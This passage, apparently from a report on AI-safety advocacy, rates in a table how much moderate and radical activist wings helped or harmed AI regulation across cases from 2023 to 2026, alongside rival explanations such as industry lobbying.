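The final table rates the evidence that each wing helped or harmed the case for regulation. "Strong" means that the result included something distinctive the group had asked for and that no other explanation fits well. "No visible effect" means that no official's decision can be linked to the group. Groups this small would probably leave no such link even if they had some influence.

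| Case | Moderate wing | Radical wing | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of 2023, Bletchley and the institutes | Fair evidence of help | Weak evidence of help, from the demand for a pause | ChatGPT, and Sunak's ambitions for Britain |
| SB 1047 and SB 53 | Strong evidence of help | No visible effect | Industry lobbying, for the weaker final law |
| Senate vote on state AI laws, 2025 | Weak evidence of help | No visible effect | States' defence of their powers, child safety and artists |
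| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Weak evidence of help | No visible effect | Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in |
| Amodei's proposals, September and November 2026 | Weak evidence of help with the voluntary accord; fair evidence of harm to relations with Washington | No visible effect | AI incidents, and distrust of AI companies |
| Midterm spending, 2026 | Weak evidence of help | No visible effect | Large Democratic gains |
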